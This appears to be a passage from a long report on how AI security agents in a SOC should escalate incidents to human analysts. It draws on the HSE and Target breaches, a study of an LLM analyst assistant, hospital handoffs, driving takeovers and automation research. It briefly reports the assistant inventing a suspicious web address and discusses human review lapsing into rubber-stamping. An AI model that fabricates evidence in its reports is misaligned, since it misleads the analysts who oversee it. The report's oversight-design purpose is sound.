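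If each person has a 90% chance of accepting the request in time, asking two people raises the chance that at least one accepts to 99%, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. An outage at the paging company would keep the request from reaching either of them, so the second attempt should go to a different person by a different route.

Finally, the agent records who is responsible for the case, since when, and which tasks have been handed over. For example, the analyst may take over the decision about isolation while the agent keeps renewing a cap on file changes. Without a record, each could leave the renewal to the other. Until someone accepts the case, the agent remains responsible for it and for finding a person to take it.

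### Warnings that led nowhere

Early on 14 May 2021, criminals set off Conti ransomware across the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. HSE managers reported that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of their IT environment. Many hospital staff went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months.

The intruder had been inside the HSE's network for eight weeks, and the signs had been noticed. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, documents a series of warnings. Most were about Cobalt Strike, a tool that ransomware groups commonly use to control the machines they have broken into.

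| Date in 2021 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike and a second attack tool on the first infected workstation | The software only monitors and blocks nothing; nobody investigates |
| 7 May | Antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike on six HSE servers | The HSE does not notice for five days |
| 10 May | Hospital C asks its security provider whether similar alerts matter | The provider replies that the risk is low |
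| 12 May | The HSE's security provider emails its security team about two servers and asks for a full scan | The HSE runs the scans the same day |
| 12 May, late evening | Hospital A tells the HSE's IT office that someone has broken into its network, apparently from the HSE | The HSE concludes the next day that the threat comes from the hospital |
| 13 May | The provider emails again about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The security team asks for the servers to be restarted |
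| 14 May, 01:00 | | The ransomware runs |

The provider's email of 12 May asked for a scan, and the HSE promptly ran one. But a scan was the wrong request, because somebody needed to decide whether an intruder controlled the servers, and nobody had been asked to do that. Both emails had the subject line "Threat Not Handled", which describes the state of the antivirus software but gives little indication of what the recipient should do.

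The wording was only part of the problem. PwC found that the HSE's staff lacked the expertise to understand what the detections meant and had no process for turning a detection into an incident. The HSE had a critical incident response service under contract, but nobody called it. The HSE employed the equivalent of about 15 full-time people in cybersecurity roles, most with a general IT background, for a health service with 130,000 staff. No senior manager was responsible for cybersecurity, so even a well-written request would have had no obvious recipient.

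Hospital A's warning was nearly right about the attack, but it failed. The emails that PwC cites were sent just before midnight, about 25 hours before the ransomware ran, with the subject lines "Query" and "Recognise these addresses??". The HSE traced the two addresses to its own servers but decided that it was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way around". It never connected the hospital's warning with its provider's emails. A single shared record of open cases might have shown them together.

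When Hospital C asked its provider about the threat, the provider considered the risk low because it believed the antivirus software had dealt with it. The software had detected Cobalt Strike on two systems but failed to quarantine the files. Hospital C opened no investigation, and the ransomware ran there too.

Two organisations did stop the attack. Hospital A called in an incident response company, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall. After its own provider warned it on 13 May, the Department of Health contacted the National Cyber Security Centre and a response company, which installed software that blocked the ransomware on most of its systems. PwC judges that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded the same way. That seems plausible, although an organisation with more than 70,000 devices might not have moved as quickly as one hospital.

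When the HSE finally shut down its network to contain the attack, it lost email and networked phones. It had no central list of staff contact details, and people improvised with several messaging services, which caused confusion. PwC recommends a severity scale that lists who must be told about an incident at each level, a separate messaging platform on which staff already have accounts, and contact details kept offline. An agent likewise needs a way to send requests that its own containment actions can't disable.

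During the 2013 breach of Target, an American retailer, software sent warnings to a professional security team. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the case from press reports and expert analyses. Target had not finished its own forensic investigation, so the report's account of what its staff saw is second-hand.

Around 28 November 2013, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November, attackers installed software to move stolen card data out of the network, and a second security product, from FireEye, raised an urgent alert that pointed to the same server. More alerts followed around 2 December, when the attackers installed updated versions of their software and began copying data out. Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach only when the Justice Department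 contacted them on 12 December, ten days after the copying began. The thieves took details of 40 million payment cards and other personal information on as many as 70 million customers.

The FireEye alert reached Target's security staff under the generic name "malware.binary". According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the staff may have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. Nobody has published what they thought, but the explanation fits what happened at another retailer, Neiman Marcus. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) reports that hackers there set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff took for false positives.

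Target had better evidence than the alert's name suggested. Two products from different companies had flagged the same server, and FireEye's software had identified the addresses the stolen data would go to. A message combining these facts would have been much harder to mistake for a routine alarm. Target also had about two days to act between the first FireEye alert and the first theft of data.

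FireEye's product could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's team had switched that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* reports experts' view that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because a wrong deletion could halt a company's email and web traffic. Target's decision was defensible. The HSE had also set the antivirus software on its servers to monitor but not block. Both organisations therefore depended for their safety on a person responding to the notices their tools kept sending.

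### What analysts keep from an AI's report

An agent built on a language model can write a much fuller message than "malware.binary". The best evidence on what analysts do with such messages comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 14 months in which two doctoral students joined a large university's SOC as junior analysts. While handling alerts there, they built an agent they called the Companion.

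An analyst gives the Companion a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert. The Companion then searches the logs, works out which device was involved and who owns it, looks up outside addresses in threat databases, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the SOC's systems but can't change them. It ran on the university's own hardware, mostly with a small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so that no sensitive data left the network.

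Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months. The researchers coded 108 tickets from six analysts and compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Three of the analysts handled 100 of the tickets.

This differs slightly from a request to intervene, because the analysts started each investigation themselves and no agent was holding off an attack while they read. But they still had to decide how much of a machine-generated account to endorse.

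The analysts used all or some of the draft's text in 98 reports (91%). They agreed with its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they changed the recommendation to no action but usually kept most of the investigation. They never added an action the Companion had not proposed.

Analysts typically put a draft into the report almost whole, and they almost completely rewrote most of the others. Only 17 tickets had a further message from an analyst to the Companion that the researchers counted as an intervention. An agent's first message has to be complete, because the reader may never ask for what is missing.

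The Companion gave uncertain verdicts more often than the analysts did. It labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. The researchers also counted 26 tickets in which the analyst deleted the stated uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. Fifteen of the alerts closed in this way came from a single detection rule for traffic to Cloudflare tunnels, which let people on the internet reach a machine inside a private network. Attackers use these tunnels, but so do students with hobby projects, and the analysts knew how common student use was at their university.

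Banstola and colleagues conclude that the Companion lacked local knowledge but did not reason badly. This is probably right for most of the tunnels. The deletions are still a little worrying, because an intruder's tunnel would look much like a student's, and anyone who later reads the closed ticket won't see that there was any doubt. Nobody independently checked the analysts' verdicts.

In all seven outright disagreements, the Companion classified the ticket as malicious and the analyst classified it as benign. The researchers call one a clear error by the Companion and the other six judgement calls. In four, the firewall had already dropped the traffic, so little was left to contain.

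#### Why screenshots mattered

At first the Companion reported its search results only as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. From 28 May the Companion also attached a screenshot of each page it had consulted. Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 afterwards. The share of the SOC's tickets on which they used it rose from near zero in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four.

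The screenshots save the reader a search. A language model can generate a false statement about what a threat database contains, but the Companion's model handled only text, so the screenshots had to come from the software that opened the page. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the later tickets.

It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the screenshots. The median similarity between draft and final report went from 50% to 96.7%, but the baseline came from only three tickets, which Banstola and colleagues acknowledge is far too few. Analysts also wrote their own instructions for the Companion, and in July the researchers introduced a new report layout, so the screenshots were not the only change. Median similarity was 98.2% under analysts' own instructions and 69.8% under the original ones, though the analysts who wrote their own may have been the keenest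 users anyway.

A genuine screenshot can also be irrelevant. In the Companion's clearest error, an alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading, and the Companion looked the malware up and reported it as though it were on the university's machine. A genuine screenshot of that page would have proved nothing about the machine. In another case, the Companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking where it came from.

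The three main users reported saving time, and the researchers put the saving at 30–50%. One user closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Another took a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, but had estimated eight for a routine ticket. The size of the saving is uncertain because the comparison relies on estimates and the analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion.

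### What the message should contain

A request should open with the decision and its deadline, so the recipient knows what the rest of the message is for. The HSE's provider reported threats and asked for a scan. A better first line would have been "Do we treat this as a break-in and call the response company tonight?"

Next, the request should include what the agent has already done and whether it worked. Hospital C's provider assumed that the antivirus software had removed the threat. In the university study, analysts struck out two recommendations because someone had already disabled the account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

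Each piece of evidence needs a source the analyst can open, as in the evidence record that AIDA's components share. The message should also list what the agent looked for and did not find, with the scope of each search. One university analyst noticed from a screenshot that the Companion had found nothing in a security tool because it had searched only one of the logs. A sentence such as "no related activity found" would not have shown the analyst how limited the search was.

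The agent should present both the innocent explanation and the hostile one, because the recipient may know a fact that shows which is right, as the analysts did with the students' tunnels. It should also name whoever could confirm the answer. It must label any text that comes from the suspect machine, or it could pass on an intruder's cover story, like the file name in Canale's simulation, as a possible explanation.

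The message ends with the options, what each would interrupt, and how to undo it. Offering several options makes sense because the university's analysts often kept an investigation but rejected its single recommendation.

The tunnel alert makes a good example. Banstola and colleagues print a real one, and a shortened version would read roughly like this:

> Severity: warning. An internal machine contacted an outside address that matches the pattern of a Cloudflare tunnel. Attackers have used these tunnels to control infected machines. We cannot confirm the cause. Please investigate and respond appropriately.

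The original is more detailed than this. It identifies the machine and the sensor and links to three articles about tunnels. But it names no recipient, no decision and no deadline, and "appropriately" leaves the whole problem with the reader. For a student's laptop this may do little harm. Suppose instead that the machine is a finance server and the time is 02:16. A good request about the same kind of traffic might read:

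> To Joan Okafor, on-call analyst. Please accept by 02:21, or the agent will call Rashid Haddad.
>
> Decision: should the agent isolate the server finance-07? Please decide by 02:45. The server sends a payment file to the bank at 03:00, and the standby server needs 15 minutes to take over. You can approve this alone.
>
> Done so far: at 02:14 the agent blocked the server's connection to the tunnel, and a test confirmed the block. The block expires at 03:14.
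>
> Evidence: at 02:08 the account svc-report started a tunnel program on finance-07 (device log, linked). At 02:10 the program connected to a Cloudflare tunnel (firewall log, linked). The account had not run this program in the past 90 days (device log, linked).
>
> Searched and not found: the agent found no planned change for tonight (calendar last updated at 18:00) and no other machines using the same tunnel in the past week (firewall log).
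>
> Search failed: the query for logins to finance-07 between 01:00 and 02:00 timed out.
>
> Possible explanations: an intruder is setting up remote access, or a contractor is repairing the reporting software without a change record. Mei Tan manages the contractor and would know. The agent called her at 02:15 and got no answer.
>
> Option 1: isolate the server. This cuts off any intruder, but the standby server has to send the payment file. To undo, release the server in the console (two minutes).
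>
> Option 2: keep only the block. Payments run as usual, but an intruder with another way in keeps access. To undo, remove the block.
>
> Option 3: lift the block, if Mei Tan confirms the repair. The agent can restore the block but can't recover any data that leaves in the meantime.
>
> If nobody decides by 02:45, the block stays and the agent sends a new request before it expires.

The times come from the time budget. If Haddad has to step in and accepts at 02:26, the remaining 17 minutes end at 02:43. Okafor can accept after reading the first two paragraphs and study the rest afterwards. The failed search has its own line, following AIDA's practice of labelling failed searches separately.

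A language model could write all this, but probably shouldn't do it alone. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. As Banstola and colleagues describe the results, summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors, but when analysts and the model wrote together, writing took less effort and the summaries became more readable and consistent.

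At 02:16 nobody is available to help the model write the request, but ordinary software can fill in much of it by copying the times, machine names, search results and expiry times from the logs. That leaves the model to draft the possible explanations, where its judgement is useful and a reader expects some doubt. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than those in the 2025 study, but a wrong server name in a request could still lead to the wrong server being taken down.

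### Structured handoffs in hospitals

Hospitals have much more experience than SOCs with passing urgent cases to a tired person at night. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* defines a handoff as a transfer of information and accountability. It describes the start of the night shift as especially risky because the doctor on duty has more patients, knows few of them, and gets less supervision. An on-call analyst works under similar conditions.

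I-PASS is a widely used format for these handoffs, and its parts resemble those of a good request:

| I-PASS element | Equivalent in a security request |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | How serious the case is, and the deadline |
| Patient summary | What happened, what the agent has done, and the evidence |
| Action list | The decision and the options |
| Situational awareness and contingency plans | Rival explanations, and what happens if nobody answers |
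| Synthesis by the receiver | The analyst restates the case and the plan |

People often leave out basic information when they have no format to follow. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* reports on 37 handoffs observed at a hospital in Sudan before training began. Only 22% included the severity of the illness, and 11% included a summary statement. In the next round, after workshops, role-play and checklists, more than two-thirds included severity.

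The strongest results come from the original study, in which Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. The programmes adopted several measures together, including training, so these reductions can't all be attributed to the format. According to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, the benefits are clear for trainees, but it is less certain whether the method lasts among experienced doctors and in other settings.

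Better handoffs don't always produce measurably better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung et al., 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine elements improved and stayed better for 18 months, but the rates of readmission and several complications did not change significantly. Readmissions and complications have many causes besides poor handoffs, so the study may not have detected a small benefit. A SOC that adopts a template can expect clearer requests, but it may not contain more attacks.

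Hospitals also find it hard to keep people using the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. An agent can enforce the format more easily because it can refuse to send a request with an empty field, but it can't tell whether the analyst has understood the request.

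The last element of I-PASS, synthesis by the receiver, is the most useful one to borrow for checking that the analyst has understood the request. An analyst who presses "accept" may still have misread the case, as the HSE's team did when it treated signs of an intruder as a job for a scan. If the analyst has to write a one-line reply in their own words, such as "isolating finance-07, payments from standby", the agent can compare it with its record and query a wrong server name before acting. This takes perhaps half a minute, so it is better suited to decisions that would take a production system offline than to blocking a single address.

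## What the analyst needs in order to take over

A clear request is wasted if the person who accepts it can't do the job. To take over an incident, an analyst has to be available, understand what has happened so far, have the skill to deal with it, and have the authority and system access to act. Any one of these can be missing while the other three are present:

| Requirement | An analyst who lacks only this |
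|---|---|
| Availability | Knows the case, the tools and the network, but is already fighting another intrusion |
| A picture of the incident | Is rested, experienced and authorised, but opens a case the agent has worked on for three hours and doesn't realise that the intruder has moved to a second server |
| Skill | Has read every record and may take any action, but has never dealt with a stolen session token (the data that keeps a user logged in), so resets the password and leaves the intruder logged in |
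| Authority and access | Knows exactly what to do, but needs approval from a manager who is asleep |

To isolate a server, an analyst also needs both permission and a working login for the tool that does it, and may have only one of them.

Meeting one requirement well rarely makes up for missing another. Before the 2021 attack on Ireland's HSE, for example, the security team was available but lacked the expertise to recognise a break-in.

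If each of the four requirements holds on 95% of nights and the gaps are independent, all four hold on only about 81% of nights. In practice the gaps tend to coincide, because the stand-in for a sick analyst is often less experienced and has fewer permissions. As a result, fewer nights have gaps, but those nights tend to have more of them.

### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeovers come from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the event that called for a takeover, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 group averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

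They also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device instead of having free hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |
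| Request the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 seconds faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers who had more time to take over took longer to do so. Zhang and colleagues distinguish being able to respond quickly from having a reason to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. Takeover time therefore depends on the deadline as well as the person, so a SOC that times its analysts in a relaxed exercise may record longer times than it would in an emergency.

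In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied takeovers without time pressure. Their 26 drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper until it asked them to take over. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers were on a simulated motorway at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. Those reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

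Under the United Nations' ten-second rule, the car could already have been braking when the slowest driver took over, although its escalating warnings would probably have made that driver respond sooner. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should allow for the whole range of drivers, not the average one.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and reached a similar conclusion. A minority of drivers need far more time than average to take over. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. In ten of the studies they reviewed, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They also warn against asking much too early, because drivers may think the request is a false alarm.

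All these times end at the driver's first response, when the driver may still have little idea of the traffic. Liang and colleagues usually count as a response a steering movement of more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. They cite an experiment in which drivers who had seven seconds to take over did so within about three seconds on average, but had poor awareness of their situation. A driving-safety paper by Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it fully.

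### People kept out of the loop

Researchers call people "out of the loop" when they only watch or approve what a machine is doing. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The crew didn't notice until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. A security agent could hide an intrusion in the same way by blocking one address after another, so the analyst sees a quiet network until the agent runs out of options.

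Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. In some trials the computer's help stopped without warning at three random moments, and the student worked alone for a minute each time. In other trials the researchers froze the screen and asked the student what was happening.

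*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that when everything worked, students did best if they chose the actions and the computer helped carry them out. But they recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. In earlier work on a navigation task, people who had lost track of events took longer to decide after an expert system failed.

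In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this finding. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall further, is that more automation improves performance while it works and worsens it when it fails. Three of the four had drawn this conclusion from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation went with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and, in the nine experiments that tested it, with worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34).

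The second correlation was much stronger, at −0.90, and covered cases where the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. This would be a good reason to have analysts keep choosing the response in some cases, but the correlation comes from only two experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four tested a return to manual work; it used air traffic controllers and found no effect. They also tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, where more automation was associated with better awareness of the situation. Their table gives no result for a return to manual work in that study, so the study doesn't settle what happens when automation fails.

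Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) continued the dispute in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which reported a simulator test with expert operators that found no trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that it did not properly test their claim. The evidence that automation makes takeovers worse is therefore fairly weak for an experienced analyst, but stronger for a novice who learned the job in a few hours, as most of the students did.

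### From seconds on a road to minutes in logs

The driving figures can't be used to estimate how long an analyst needs. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers take longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to notice and process the request. In the earlier example of a 22-minute response, the analyst spends 15 minutes understanding and deciding and only two acting. Unlike a driver, who can see the road by looking up, the analyst has to search for each fact, and an intruder may have changed the records.

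The analyst may also need facts that no log contains. In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues point out that security staff and the people who run the business can interpret the same data differently, because each group knows only part of the context. The analyst may therefore have to reach someone outside the SOC to understand the incident, and that person may also be asleep.

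The long tail of takeover times probably does carry over from driving to security operations. If nine takeovers in ten take 18 minutes and the tenth takes an hour, the average is about 22 minutes. A SOC that allows 30 minutes would look safe on average but still be late one time in ten. The causes of delay would differ, since an analyst is more likely to be held up by an expired password or an undocumented server than by reading a newspaper, as a driver might be.

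An analyst in a SOC can also respond without understanding the incident. They can accept a request and isolate a server within a minute without knowing that the intruder has a second way in. Timing how long the analyst takes to name the affected machines and accounts correctly would be more useful than timing the response. In a real incident nobody knows the right answer until later, so a SOC can measure this reliably only in an exercise.

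Drivers and analysts both take over more slowly when they are busy with something else. A driver can put down a newspaper without consequence, but an analyst's other task is often another incident, and leaving that investigation half-finished may leave an intruder active elsewhere.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, an article about industrial plants and aircraft that still shapes this debate. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and with watching for failures in the rest.

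Automation leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the practice that keeps their skills from fading. An operator who was once experienced may no longer be after years of monitoring. The machine tends to fail in unusual situations, when the operator needs more skill than usual. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by running it, so the first generation under automation relies on knowledge that the next generation has no chance to gain.

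Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because people rarely intervene in it. Training costs may therefore offset some of what an organization saves on analysts by buying a security agent.

The argument fits a SOC quite well. An agent that closes routine phishing cases takes away the work from which junior analysts learn what an ordinary login looks like, and then sends them the cases where a malicious login is hard to tell from an ordinary one.

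However, the loss of useful practice from automation may be smaller than this argument implies. Most routine alerts are harmless, and closing a thousand of them may teach an analyst very little about ransomware. Analysts could use the hours that automation saves for better practice, though organisations may not use the time that way.

### What researchers have measured of skill loss

Laboratory studies of people out of the loop provide little evidence about skill loss, although researchers often cite them for it. Kaber and Endsley list the decay of manual skills among the consequences of automation, but each of their students took part in four ten-minute trials, which is too little time to lose a skill. These experiments test whether people have an up-to-date picture of the situation. A good briefing can partly restore that picture, but it can't restore a lost skill.

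The best-known direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

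That is a relative fall of about a fifth among experts within months. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small. The study was observational, with no comparison group of clinics that never got the tool. The clinics did many more colonoscopies in total during the second period, and busier doctors may miss more. It's unclear whether the doctors had lost the ability to see adenomas or had become less attentive without the AI's prompts.

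Scanning a video for growths resembles a quick first check of alerts more than a long investigation, so the result probably applies best to triage. Nobody seems to have made a comparable before-and-after measurement of SOC analysts. The university analysts who worked with the Companion agent still used their own knowledge of the network to reject about a third of its recommendations. This suggests that they had not lost that knowledge after four months, but nobody tested them without the agent.

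### How far analysts differ on the same queue

A staffing plan that only counts analysts assumes that they are interchangeable. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) gave three analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company the same 2,000 past alerts, about half of which the company had earlier judged to be threats.

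| | Alerts escalated | Escalations that were threats | Threats escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 62.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| Analyst 2 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| Analyst 4 | 24.2% | 51.3% | 25.1% |

On average, the analysts agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Analyst 1 caught nearly every threat, while Analyst 2 missed 19 in 20. Analyst 3 worked on other queues.

Half the alerts were threats, so Analyst 2 would have done better by choosing at random. That suggests the analyst applied a wrong rule to a large group of similar alerts. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes, or little more than a second per alert, so the analysts almost certainly decided in bulk. The 2,000 decisions then amount to far fewer independent judgements, and one mistake about a common type of alert could account for much of the gap. The analysts could also answer "needs more info", which the study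 doesn't count as an escalation.

The queue was also unusual because it left out the groups of alerts that two of the researchers' models had ranked highest. On one of those models' queues, Analysts 2 and 3 agreed moderately well, and every alert they escalated was a threat. Even there, one escalated 6.1% of the alerts and the other 14.3%.

The study had too few analysts, and their decisions were too hurried, to show how much analysts differ in general, but it gives a SOC good reason to check its own analysts. The 0.0625% threshold in the earlier cost example assumed an analyst who recognises 80% of attacks. For one who recognises only 4.8%, the threshold rises to about 1%, because the review catches far fewer attacks. An agent with one fixed threshold would treat both analysts as equally likely to recognise an attack.

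### Keeping the skill

Analysts could make up for lost practice by handling some alerts without the agent. A SOC with 100 alerts a day could set aside five, which at 45 minutes each would take less than four hours of analyst time a day. This would keep analysts familiar with the search tools and with what normal activity looks like.

A manual rotation of five random alerts a day would give a team little practice with attacks. If one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, the rotation would include one about every 200 days, and only one analyst would get it. The colonoscopy study is also discouraging, because the doctors' results fell after the AI arrived even though nearly half of the examinations were still done without it. Manual rotations seem worth having because they take little effort, but no trial in a SOC has shown that they preserve skill.

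Drills can give analysts practice with attacks they don't see in ordinary work. The best support for drills in the driving research is that drivers took over about a second faster the second time, a large improvement when the average takeover took 2.72 seconds. However, the second takeover often came in the same session or repeated the same scenario. This shows that rehearsal helps with something similar soon afterwards, but a SOC needs a drill to help with an attack months later.

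The drills should therefore use unfamiliar incidents. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general methods as well as particular answers. In a SOC, for example, analysts could practice starting from a single suspicious account and working out, without the agent's summary, which machines the intruder could have reached.

A realistic drill starts in the middle of an incident, as a real takeover does. The organiser can replay an old intrusion on a test network, let the agent take several steps, and then page the analyst on duty. The organiser then records when the analyst accepts, when the analyst can correctly name the affected machines, whether the chosen response is right, and whether the analyst's own login can carry it out. Each of these tests one of the four requirements, so a slow result shows what needs fixing. If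 the analyst spent ten minutes looking for a password, more training in malware won't help. (The same records can serve as audit evidence.)

### On-call limits and a dedicated role

An analyst who is listed as available may be too exhausted to take over. In automated driving, drivers with their eyes closed took over more than a second later than alert ones, but few studies tested this, and we can infer little from it about somebody woken from deep sleep to read logs. The case for on-call limits rests mostly on ordinary knowledge about fatigue. For example, an analyst who handles two 45-minute cases in the middle of the night loses much more than 90 minutes of sleep.

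A sensible limit is two cases per analyst, with the third going to another person. The limit should never stop the agent from sending requests, because an intruder could exploit that. The analyst also needs time to recover the next day, or they will be tired on the day shift.

Yaich and colleagues divide the work of a SOC into 29 functions, such as prioritising alerts and planning a response, and propose a thirtieth, "Agent Collaboration and Oversight", which covers supervising the agents during operations and deciding how to configure them. They classify most of the high-value functions as demanding close attention, so an analyst who has to oversee an agent while performing one of them will probably neglect something.

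This proposal is untested, but it could shorten takeovers because someone who has followed the agent's work all evening already understands part of the situation when a request arrives. However, the job could become pure monitoring, which Kaber and Endsley consider one of the tasks people do worst. To avoid this, the SOC could rotate the role weekly and give its holder active work, such as investigating a sample of closed alerts by hand and running the drills.

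### Staffing for requests that arrive together

SentinelOne expects one analyst to handle many investigations at once with AI. This may work while AI agents do the investigating, but it can fail when several of them request help at the same time.

Consider a SOC that gets 24 requests a day, each of which occupies an analyst for 45 minutes. That is 18 hours of work in 24, so one person on duty at all times seems to be enough. But requests don't arrive at neat intervals. Erlang's formula, which telephone engineers developed to decide how many lines an exchange needs, gives the share of requests that find everybody busy:

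B = (aⁿ/n!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ/n!)

Here n is the number of analysts on duty and a is the average workload, measured in analysts (0.75 in this example). The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that any request made when no analyst is free goes elsewhere, for instance to an outside response company.

| Analysts on duty | Requests that find everybody busy | Number affected |
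|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | About 10 a day |
| 2 | 14% | About 3 a day |
| 3 | 3.3% | Fewer than 1 a day |
| 4 | 0.6% | About 1 a week |

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week. After holidays, sickness and training, an analyst may cover about 33 of them, so each seat needs about five people. Two seats need ten people, more than many SOCs have. Those SOCs would have to rely on analysts on call at home, have the system send fewer requests, or buy outside help.

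The table is also too optimistic for the worst nights, because attacks don't arrive independently, and one intruder can set off requests about several systems within minutes. Suppose three requests arrive at 02:00, each leaving 30 minutes before serious harm, and an analyst takes five minutes to accept them and then 17 minutes per case. One analyst working alone would finish the cases after 22, 39 and 56 minutes, so two would be late. With two analysts, one case would still be late, so handling all three in time would take three analysts.

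A holding action that slows the attack can reduce the number of analysts needed. If it extends each deadline to 60 minutes, one analyst can finish all three cases in time, but only by moving from one to the next without delay. If the analyst needs five minutes to reorient at each switch, the last case ends after 66 minutes. Two analysts would finish all three cases after 44 minutes, which leaves some time for a slow takeover. For this SOC, two analysts with a tested holding action are probably a better plan than three analysts without one.

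If the three requests come from the same intrusion, the agent should group them and give them to one lead analyst, and the second analyst should help. Otherwise each analyst sees only part of the attack, and one may reconnect a machine that the other has just isolated. When both analysts are busy, the next request should go to an outside response company. The on-call analyst needs the company's phone number and permission to call without asking a manager first.

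## How human review becomes a formality

An analyst can be awake, skilled and authorised to act, and still approve whatever the agent proposes. Oversight is then only nominal, meaning that a person is formally responsible but could not or would not change the outcome. The organisation's records look the same as those of a SOC with careful reviewers, because both show an analyst's name beside every decision.

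Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output with less checking than the case needs. As this becomes a habit, the reviewer gradually stops looking for mistakes, even though the system still depends on someone to catch them.

### How careful reviewers stop checking

An analyst might check 40 alerts a day that an agent has marked as benign. If the agent mislabels one in 200, the analyst has an error to find about once a working week. If a better model mislabels one in 2,000, that drops to about once every ten weeks. The checks in between change nothing, so checking starts to feel pointless.

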